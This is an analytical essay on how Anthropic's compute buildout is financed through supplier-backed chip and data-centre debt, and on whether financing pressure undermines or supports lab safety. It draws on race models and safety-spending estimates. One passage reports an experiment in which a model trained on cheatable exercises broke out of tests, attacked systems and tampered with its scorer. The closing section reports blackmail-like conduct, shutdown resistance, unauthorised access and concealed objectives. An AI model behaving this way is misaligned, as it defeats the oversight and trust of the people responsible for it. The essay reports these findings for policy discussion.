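| $26 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $15 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $9 billion | nothing |
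| $5 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $19 billion | nothing |

The A1 and A2 lenders lose money only if Broadcom cannot pay or the shortfall exceeds Broadcom's maximum exposure of $29 billion. They therefore rely mostly on Broadcom's credit and only indirectly on Anthropic's. Broadcom's exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent.

For Broadcom, $29 billion is a large but bearable sum. Its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter to early May, so the worst case would use up a little under nine months of cash flow. But if Anthropic defaulted, it would most likely do so during a slump in demand for AI, when used TPUs would fetch little and Broadcom's own sales would be falling.

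Epoch AI estimates the backstop's value to investors from the 2.75-percentage-point gap between the A2 and B rates, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI calls this an upper bound, because the A2 lenders also get paid before the B lenders and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone. But the B debt is only 13% of the total. Investors who took $4.5 billion of unprotected risk on Anthropic at 8.5% might have demanded a much higher rate to take $34.5 billion of it. If so, the backstop was worth more than Epoch AI's estimate.

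### Five data-centre loans with Google's support

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the chips, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of servers. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings from them and provide the space to Anthropic. The last column below is the debt divided by the capacity.

| Site | Developer | Server capacity | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
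|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 billion |

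Epoch AI estimates that a typical hyperscaler data centre costs about $14 billion per gigawatt, excluding servers. If these sites cost about the same, lenders are financing three-quarters of construction on average, and nearly all of it at River Bend and Meridian Arc.

Google supports the loans by promising to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The terms vary by site. At Lake Mariner, in New York State, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a final payment towards the debt. In return, it received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf.

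Google's promise takes effect only when a building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has committed to fund the buildings' completion. That may be one reason the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip debt. Epoch AI also points to the limits on Google's support.

The lenders also have to plan further ahead than those who paid for the chips, because Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner lasts ten years and Anthropic's lease on the TPUs lasts five. Someone will have to fill the building with new equipment halfway through Fluidstack's lease.

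### Suppliers that finance their customers

Google and Broadcom both gain from the sales that their promises make possible, and Google also owns shares in Anthropic. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, a term that fits best when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products.

A hypothetical chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in a lab, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of the company's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make. (This is a 70% profit margin; Broadcom's across its whole business is 69%.) The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit, although no outside customer has paid for anything and it has $3 billion less cash than before. If the lab's shares later become worthless, the chip maker writes off $10 billion. Over the whole period it has lost $3 billion, but it reported the profit years before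 the loss.

In the best-known case, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a non-binding letter of intent in September 2025, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026 Nvidia committed $30 billion as part of an OpenAI funding round.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which rents compute from AWS, has had a large effect on Amazon's accounts. Amazon (2026) reported a net profit of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which included a non-cash pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. In the third quarter, net profit fell to $20.7 billion, even though Amazon's operating margin was the highest it had ever reported.

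Critics worry that supplier finance makes demand look stronger than it is, since some buyers could not have paid without the seller's help, and that it exposes the seller to losses. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, called the backstop "a risky move by Broadcom to boost demand for its chips". They noted that Nvidia has used similar methods but has much more money to absorb a loss. Losses would also tend to come at the same time. FactSet found that the hyperscalers as a group depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, so trouble at one lab could hurt its landlord, its chip supplier and the companies that guaranteed its debts.

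Defenders reply that manufacturers have always helped customers finance their purchases. Makers of aircraft and farm machinery lend to their customers or guarantee their loans, partly because they can find a new user for repossessed equipment more easily than a bank can. Broadcom's right to take over Anthropic's lease serves the same purpose. Epoch AI argues that the special purpose vehicle makes risk easier to understand, because the contract specifies who gets paid first and when Broadcom has to step in. Meta made a comparable promise to support the value of its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and the bonds that financed the project trade at prices close to those of Meta's own bonds.

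The defenders are mostly right about the Broadcom deal. Banks and insurers provided the money, Broadcom published its maximum exposure, and Anthropic had fast-growing revenue to pay the rent. The critics' case is stronger for share purchases, where the supplier's cash comes back to it as sales. It is also stronger for the industry as a whole, because an investor can read the terms of one backstop but will struggle to find out how many commitments depend on the same two labs.

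### Whether finance limits the growth of compute

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its main evidence was that lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI considered this a good test because much of the financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

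Lenders completed the $34.5 billion chip deal in June 2026. By then Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and it had just raised $65 billion from investors who valued it at $965 billion. The other $15.2 billion had Google's support. The case therefore shows that lenders will finance a fast-growing lab with a strong guarantor, but it gives little evidence of what they would do for a weaker lab.

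Shares in AI companies have fallen sharply since Epoch AI wrote. Alphabet lost 12.6% on 29 October, its largest one-day fall since it listed, and Meta fell 7% after its results. Lending for chips nevertheless continued. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Broadcom was in talks over a second deal, which the companies announced on 26 October. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report, describes another special purpose vehicle that will buy chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom again supports the senior lenders, who are providing about $43.5 billion.

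That leaves $19.5 billion, or 31% of the total, from investors who rank behind the senior lenders, compared with 13% in the June deal. If Broadcom's support covers only the senior debt, lenders have become more willing to take a risk on Anthropic itself. But the announcement came three days before Alphabet's record fall, and the banks that arranged the senior debt may still have to sell much of it to other investors.

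Lack of money has not led the hyperscalers to cut their plans. Microsoft made a small cut because of late deliveries, and Amazon expects to spend considerably more in 2027. In late 2026, construction and equipment limited compute more than finance did.

The financing shows some signs of strain. Investors' orders for Amazon's most recent $25 billion bond were 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March. Oracle is one step away from losing its investment-grade rating, and many funds cannot buy bonds below that level.

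Guarantors can also back only a limited amount of debt. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At the price of the June deal, that would take around $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same proportion as in June, it would be guaranteeing up to $580 billion, about 14 years of its current operating cash flow. Its exposure would never reach that total at once, since labs would be paying off the early deals while the later ones were starting. Still, Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would increase if it made several such deals in quick succession. The second deal was almost twice the size of the first.

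Growth at the recent pace would test lenders much harder. If the five hyperscalers' capex and operating cash flow were both $200 billion a quarter in late 2026, and each kept growing at the rate Epoch AI measured, the companies would have to raise about $94 billion a quarter from outside a year later. After two years they would have to raise about $275 billion a quarter, or $1.1 trillion a year, which is more than all the debt they had in mid-2026. Investors may well fund the first of those years, but they are very unlikely to fund many more unless AI revenue grows much faster than the hyperscalers' cash flow has so far. In the forecasts that FactSet collected, spending growth slows long before then, with spending rising from over $690 billion in the 2026 financial year to a little over $900 billion in 2028.

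## The case that financing pressure weakens safety

Many people who work on AI safety think that large compute bills push labs to take risks, for the following reasons:

1. A frontier lab owes large payments for compute, and most of them fall due whether or not it uses the chips.
2. It can keep up with the payments only if its revenue grows, and revenue depends on having one of the best models.
3. Each month that the lab holds back a new model therefore costs it money.
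4. Safety testing and restraint are the easiest things to cut, since customers notice a late model at once but may never notice a skipped test.

Some lab leaders accept much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can set off "a race to the bottom" that makes AI more dangerous. He wants labs to slow down together, which would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a lab slowing down alone would lose some of that advantage. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, made the point more directly in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, he told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

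Former employees make a similar complaint. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get compute.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that labs often cut planned safety evaluations short when a rival announces a breakthrough, and that quarterly pressure from investors leaves little time for safety work that takes months. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes how this might happen at Anthropic: if OpenAI released a stronger model first, analysts could decide that Anthropic was "slow and too safe". But if investors paid more for shares in a cautious company, the pressure would favour safety.

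### How well the argument fits Anthropic

Anthropic's S-1 supports the first half of the argument. Kahn quotes the company as saying that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments. But many of its customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has started offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. In June 2026, though, it had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the next three months. Some of Anthropic's own payments aren't fixed either. Its May deal with xAI, for example, lets either side cancel on 90 days' notice.

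The evidence that revenue depends on having the best model is more mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter, which was slow growth by the company's standards. Mowshowitz mainly blames models that compared poorly with rivals', though customers also disliked the data-retention rules on one model and summer may be a weak season. Even so, a lab that grows 45% in a bad quarter can evidently fall behind for a few months without losing its income. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand. A lab with the same bills but small reserves would be in a much weaker position, and other labs' finances are harder to inspect.

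### Why a lab might neglect its own safety

An AI disaster would hurt the lab that caused it, so one might expect labs to be careful out of self-interest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to show why this may not be enough. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the outcome depends on:

- **capability (c):** a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ
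- **safety (s):** how much care the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete)
- **the number of teams (n)**
- **enmity (e):** how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster)
- **information:** whether teams know their own capability, or everyone's

The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more care (a higher s) slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team scores 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

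Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. On the other hand, the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

s = µ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if µ is at least e × n

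The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding more teams usually does too. More surprisingly, information about rivals also raises the risk in these examples, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

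This model doesn't include money, but debt could be represented as higher enmity, since a lab with large bills loses more when a rival wins. With five uninformed teams, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 triples the risk of disaster. The cost of AI might also favour safety. A high µ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners, and if winning mainly takes enormous compute, a lab gains little by skipping tests. With µ = 5, even five completely hostile teams would choose full safety if they knew nothing about capabilities.

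### Newer race models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for labs to race. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the expected loss from the risk it creates for everyone. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable.

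| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but a lead does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard (the running total of the monthly risks of catastrophe) by at least

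N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan's values are 3, 0.25%, 7.5% and 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule it is just r, or 0.25%.

The cost of capital enters this formula only through r. Anthropic's unguaranteed chip debt carries 8.5% yearly interest, or about 0.7% a month. Using that monthly rate for r raises the racing hurdle from 8.3% to 9.6%. Expensive capital makes a lab less willing to wait, but competition for the prize matters far more.

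Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The large role of competition is therefore partly a result of these choices. Gan attributes 65% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule to competition for the prize, but this share drops to 44% if the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%. The model also leaves out customer revenue, so its labs have no monthly bills to meet.

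Stricter safety requirements help less than expected if labs can still choose their speed. When Gan's model required every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs put the rest into capability research, and the risk fell only from 75% to 54%.

Self-interest can also lead firms to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at whatever speed they like while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, the leader can profitably pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist. Suppose that the risk of disaster is constant once firms get ahead of safety research, and that racing makes both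 firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than keeping pace with safety research would. Both firms would then be better off keeping pace if racing carried a disaster risk above about 10% a year.

Financial pressure matters because firms that discount future profits more heavily are more likely to race. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide what their unreleased models can do. Whether firms race depends heavily on how dangerous their leaders think the technology is, and leaders disagree about this.

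People behave somewhat as the race models predict, at least in a simplified setting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that those who fell behind took more risks. Unlike the participants, company boards face lawsuits and reputational damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that liability, coordination and demand for reliable products can all change the outcome, so one has to show the effect of competition case by case.

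### Compute prices and the "safety tax"

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closer to the question of finance, because labs in their model buy compute. Each lab divides its purchases between performance, which helps it win, and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

"Safety" here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B are constants, while α and β measure how much extra compute improves each kind of work. The important term, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A high θ means a large safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

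If α and β are both 0.5 and a lab doubles both kinds of compute, safety changes by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). The odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 29% if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical labs, more expensive compute improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Cheaper compute can therefore improve or worsen safety, depending on how quickly safety becomes more difficult.

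Supplier finance works a little like a subsidy. Broadcom's guarantee, for example, lets Anthropic borrow more cheaply. In the model, a very large subsidy to one lab makes disaster very unlikely, because the lab gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can increase the danger by making the race closer. Helping a lab that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually improves safety, but helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces it. Since several labs get help from suppliers, none is likely to gain the decisive lead that would make a subsidy safe.

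In the model, a lab can buy less compute if it wants less, but under a real, fixed compute contract, it pays for its full capacity whether or not it uses it all. Running a chip for another hour costs little more than leaving it idle, so the lab has a strong incentive to keep every chip busy, though not necessarily on building a more capable AI model.

### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic's recent revenue is about $17 billion a quarter, or $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 20%, delaying its release by a month would cost about $1.1 billion in sales. The 20% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

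| Assumption | Sales lost through a month's delay |
|---|---|
| The model raises revenue by 5% | $0.3 billion |
| The model raises revenue by 20% | $1.1 billion |
| The model raises revenue by 50% | $2.8 billion |
| 20%, but the lab has chips to serve only half the extra demand | $0.6 billion |
| 20%, and customers worth 3% of revenue leave for a rival for a year | $3.2 billion |

Losing customers for a long time can cost a lab more than delaying a release, so labs worry a lot about a rival releasing first.

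The direct cost of testing is almost certainly much smaller. Labs rarely publish it, but Anthropic's research compute gives a rough ceiling. Research took 80% of the company's compute bill in the first half of the year. If it took the same share of the third quarter's bill of almost $10 billion, it cost about $2.7 billion a month. Testing that used 5% of research compute would cost about $130 million a month, plus salaries. Testing would have to use over 40% of research compute to cost as much as the $1.1 billion delay.

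A lab under financial pressure has little reason to cut its testing budget but a strong reason to shorten the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Testing during training costs almost nothing in lost sales. The pressure most threatens tests that need the finished model and take weeks, or that reveal a problem nobody can fix quickly.

Fixed payments add little to the cost of delay. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used about 15 cents of compute to serve customers for each dollar of revenue. If it could buy that compute only as needed, losing $1.1 billion of sales would save it about $170 million, whereas with fixed contracts it saves nothing. A lab would lose the other $1 billion or so even if it had no fixed contracts or debt. Fixed payments matter much more when a lab is short of cash, because a bad quarter could then mean missing a payment or raising money on poor terms.

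Shareholders should sometimes want a delay. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, a month's delay that costs $1.1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a disaster that destroys the company by a little over 0.1 percentage points. Managers who believe the danger is real could easily expect a reduction that large. But this calculation includes only the shareholders' losses, and a disaster could do far more harm to everyone else.

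### Moving chips from training to customers

Critics reply that a lab that slows its training can use the chips to serve customers instead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's S-1, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. The S-1 states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. In spring 2026 Axios reported that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages, and that Anthropic was already scheduling training around peak hours.

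With research compute at four times the amount serving customers, moving 5% of it to customers in the first half of 2026 would have increased Anthropic's capacity to serve them by 20%. If customers had bought all the extra capacity at existing prices, revenue would have risen by about 20%, as much as the new model brings in the example above. The share needed for the same increase could be somewhat higher than 5%. Gan calculates that at least 73% of the company's compute spending went on things other than paying customers, which would put the share at no more than about 7%.

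Anthropic hadn't already moved the chips, probably partly because customers would not have bought that much more at existing prices and partly because the company thought the research was worth more than the revenue. Both reasons weaken the reply. Some customer payments are also subscriptions, which bring in no extra money when subscribers use more.

Halving research compute would also slow progress towards the next model by only 29%, if, as Gan assumes, progress varies with the square root of research compute. On the same assumptions, a lab that spends as large a share on research as Anthropic does should take extra compute for safety from capability research before taking it from customers, because customers then lose less for each unit of risk removed. The result depends on the square-root assumption, which is a guess about AI research in general.

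The reply is therefore quite strong for a lab with suitable chips and customers waiting. It fails if demand falls, because moving chips from training to serving customers then brings in little money, just when the lab most needs it. Amodei has said that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, Axios reported. A long delay could cause the same problem at a single lab, since customers may lose interest in its old model once a rival releases a better one.

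The chips may also be poorly suited to serving customers, which depends less on fast connections between chips than training does, and more on memory and quick responses. A lab may therefore pay for networking that its customers don't need. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that if its needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. If the safety problem is in a model already on sale, giving that model more chips makes the problem worse.

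If all the labs slowed down together, they would be offering their spare capacity to the same customers. Suppose each lab divided its compute as Anthropic does and moved a quarter of its research compute to serving customers. Capacity for customers would double, so the labs' combined revenue would rise only if the price fell by less than half. They might well earn less for a while, but none would lose customers to a rival's newer model.

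## The case that commercial success supports safety

Anthropic holds that a lab has to succeed commercially to make AI safer. *Claude's constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's models should behave, says that commercial success lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. The company's leaders add that business customers prefer safe products. The share filing has prompted the further argument that public markets force a lab to disclose its risks and let investors price them.

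### Why safety researchers want frontier models

The research argument goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which gives four reasons to study the largest models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using written principles.
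- Researchers want methods that will work on future models, so they have to see how results change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

More institutions could once have afforded frontier AI research. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that training a leading model cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research, roughly the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation.

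Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that few outsiders could have run. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed exercises from the company's own reinforcement learning, all of which let a model earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with the program that scored it. None of the company's public models they tested misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that cheating in training can make a model willing to take long sequences of harmful actions.

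Amodei thinks such work was barely possible a few years ago. He compares studying the risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

But safety researchers only need access to frontier models, which someone else can build. Government institutes in the United States and Britain already test models from Anthropic and other developers, as Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* notes. Anyone can also download and retrain the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the closed ones. Outsiders still lack the leading labs' training exercises and records, so the argument is stronger for research on how labs train their models than for tests of finished models.

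The argument also supports staying near the frontier more than it supports leading. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and was able to use it for safety research before selling it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences".

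Anthropic is now one of the leading AI companies, and critics say it speeds up the race. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and as a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei has named the same process, known as recursive self-improvement, as his first reason for wanting the industry to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race" (Fortune, 2026).

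In the race models, an extra competitor usually raises the risk of disaster. Amodei believes that one or two more years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If so, a lab that has brought those capabilities forward by even a few months has used up some of that time. He argues that holding back would leave AI to authoritarian powers. That is a reason for democratic countries to have leading labs, but the United States would have several even without Anthropic. Nobody can observe how fast the other labs would have moved without Anthropic, so the size of its effect on the pace of AI development is a matter of judgement.

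### What labs spend on safety

No frontier lab appears to publish what it spends on safety research, in either money or compute. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI risks, but gives no number. "Substantial" could mean 5% of Anthropic's research compute, which would be about $485 million in the first half of 2026, or 30%, which would be $2.9 billion.

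Outsiders have counted staff instead. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money spent on capabilities. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the column's count of roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count excludes engineers who spend part of their time on safety, and the labs have no common definition of a safety job.

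Safety researchers may be a large share of the field even though they are a small share of these companies' staff. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, including those at the labs. The two counts use different definitions and dates, but they suggest that the four labs employ roughly half of the field. This is fairly good evidence that AI revenue and investment pay for safety research that otherwise might not happen.

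It is less clear that safety research keeps up as a lab grows. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share of posts about safety had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. But blog post counts are a poor measure of research, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams started to publish more.

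Even if safety's share of spending also fell, the amount could have grown. Anthropic's compute spending is increasing about fourfold a year, so if safety's share halved in a year, safety researchers would still have about twice as much compute, while capability researchers would have more than four times as much. Whether that is progress depends on how quickly AI becomes harder to make safe, which is unknown and also determines whether cheaper compute helps in Jensen and colleagues' model.

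Labs can also reassign product staff. In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The number of engineers moved equals 40% of Olson's count for all four labs. Their work also had clear commercial value because it protected customers' data and the company's own models.

The overlap between safety research and commercial work makes any spending figure hard to interpret. Anthropic argued in 2023 that training models on human ratings of their answers was real safety research, even though it also made the models easier to sell. A lab that sells its models has an obvious reason to fund work of that kind. It has much less commercial reason to fund research on whether a model is hiding something, unless customers or regulators ask for it.

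### The race to the top

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that companies compete on safety. A careful lab shows that it can adopt a costly safety practice and still succeed. Rivals then lose their excuse for not adopting it, and customers, employees and governments start to expect it. The careful lab has to be successful for this to work, since few competitors would copy a failing company.

The main example is the responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as a model's measured capabilities become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon now have safety frameworks too, which GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines. OpenAI was the first to adopt two more recent practices, after agents attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was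 the second of the leading labs to disclose a pause in some of its training. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says that OpenAI had already published a review of its incident by METR, an independent evaluator, while Anthropic was still planning one.

| Practice | First lab to announce it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy | Anthropic, September 2023 | At least five other companies published safety frameworks |
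| Pausing some training after an incident | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks |
| Independent incident review by METR | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic planned one |
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic asked governments to require it of other labs |

Practices evidently spread between labs, but commercial success is only one possible cause. Governments also pushed for the frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. The pauses and reviews followed embarrassing incidents. They also suggest that the lab with the strongest reputation for safety is not always the first to act.

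Looser standards can spread in the same way. GovAI found that all six companies' frameworks allow them to judge a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model has raised the yearly chance of some attack from 1% to 3%. A second model with equally weak safeguards might raise it only to 3.2%, because attackers can already use the first. Its maker can say it added 0.2 percentage points, although the two models together added 2.2. GovAI thinks it is often appropriate to compare risk with a baseline, since this shows how much a model increases risk. But when the baseline is a competitor's poorly protected model, other labs can use it to justify equally weak safeguards.

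Anthropic's policy now depends partly on its rivals. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes the February revision, under which the company will delay dangerous development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The condition makes some sense, because a pause by a lab that is behind may change little. But it also makes the commitment weakest when labs are closely matched.

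*Don't rely on a race to the top* objects more broadly that competition can push labs to be safer, but safety may require that no lab behaves dangerously. If four out of five labs adopt a practice, it can greatly reduce ordinary harms and still fail to prevent a catastrophe caused by the fifth. Amodei accepts much of this in his recent proposals, since Anthropic will act alone only on the first of his three steps, the outside evaluators.

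### What business customers pay for

Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety work and sales, because "businesses value trust and reliability". In WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, Anthropic's president compares publishing a model's faults to a carmaker publishing crash tests. She argues that this gives buyers confidence and makes other companies meet the same standard.

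Commercial pressure works well for faults that customers notice. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes OpenAI and Anthropic both hurrying to fix untrustworthy behaviour that users had complained about. A company that lets an AI agent work on its computers also has good reason to want one that stays within its instructions, and that restraint could prevent much worse accidents.

Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. A bank wants a model that keeps its data private and calculates correctly. It gains almost nothing from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a biological weapon, and it loses a little whenever those safeguards block one of its legitimate requests. Crash tests have a similar limit, because drivers care most about protecting the people inside the car. Customers would care more about protecting others if courts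 held them liable for harm their AI agents did.

Anthropic's sales don't show how much customers value safety, because its models are also very capable. *Two Anthropics* describes its deals with companies such as Pfizer and United Airlines as ordinary contracts won against competitors. The insurer AIG, another customer, reported that some underwriting work went eight to ten times faster. The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test of whether safety affects sales, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real computer systems. Revenue still rose 45%, and Mowshowitz does not list the incidents among the causes of the slower growth.

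One very large customer, the US government, has punished Anthropic for its restrictions. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). A government with political motives is an unusual customer, and Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly despite the loss. But a lab with fewer other buyers might have given in.

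### What Anthropic disclosed to investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research praised this transparency in Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, which reports that risks fill 93 of the S-1's 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quote other passages. Anthropic tells investors that:

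- **Catastrophe:** advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that some of its own staff share.
- **Pace:** now that its models help with research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".
- **Misbehaviour:** AI models, including its own, have acted in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, though it found no evidence that they had goals beyond their tasks.
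- **Internal use:** its models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could undermine that work or the training of later models.
- **Measurement:** models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

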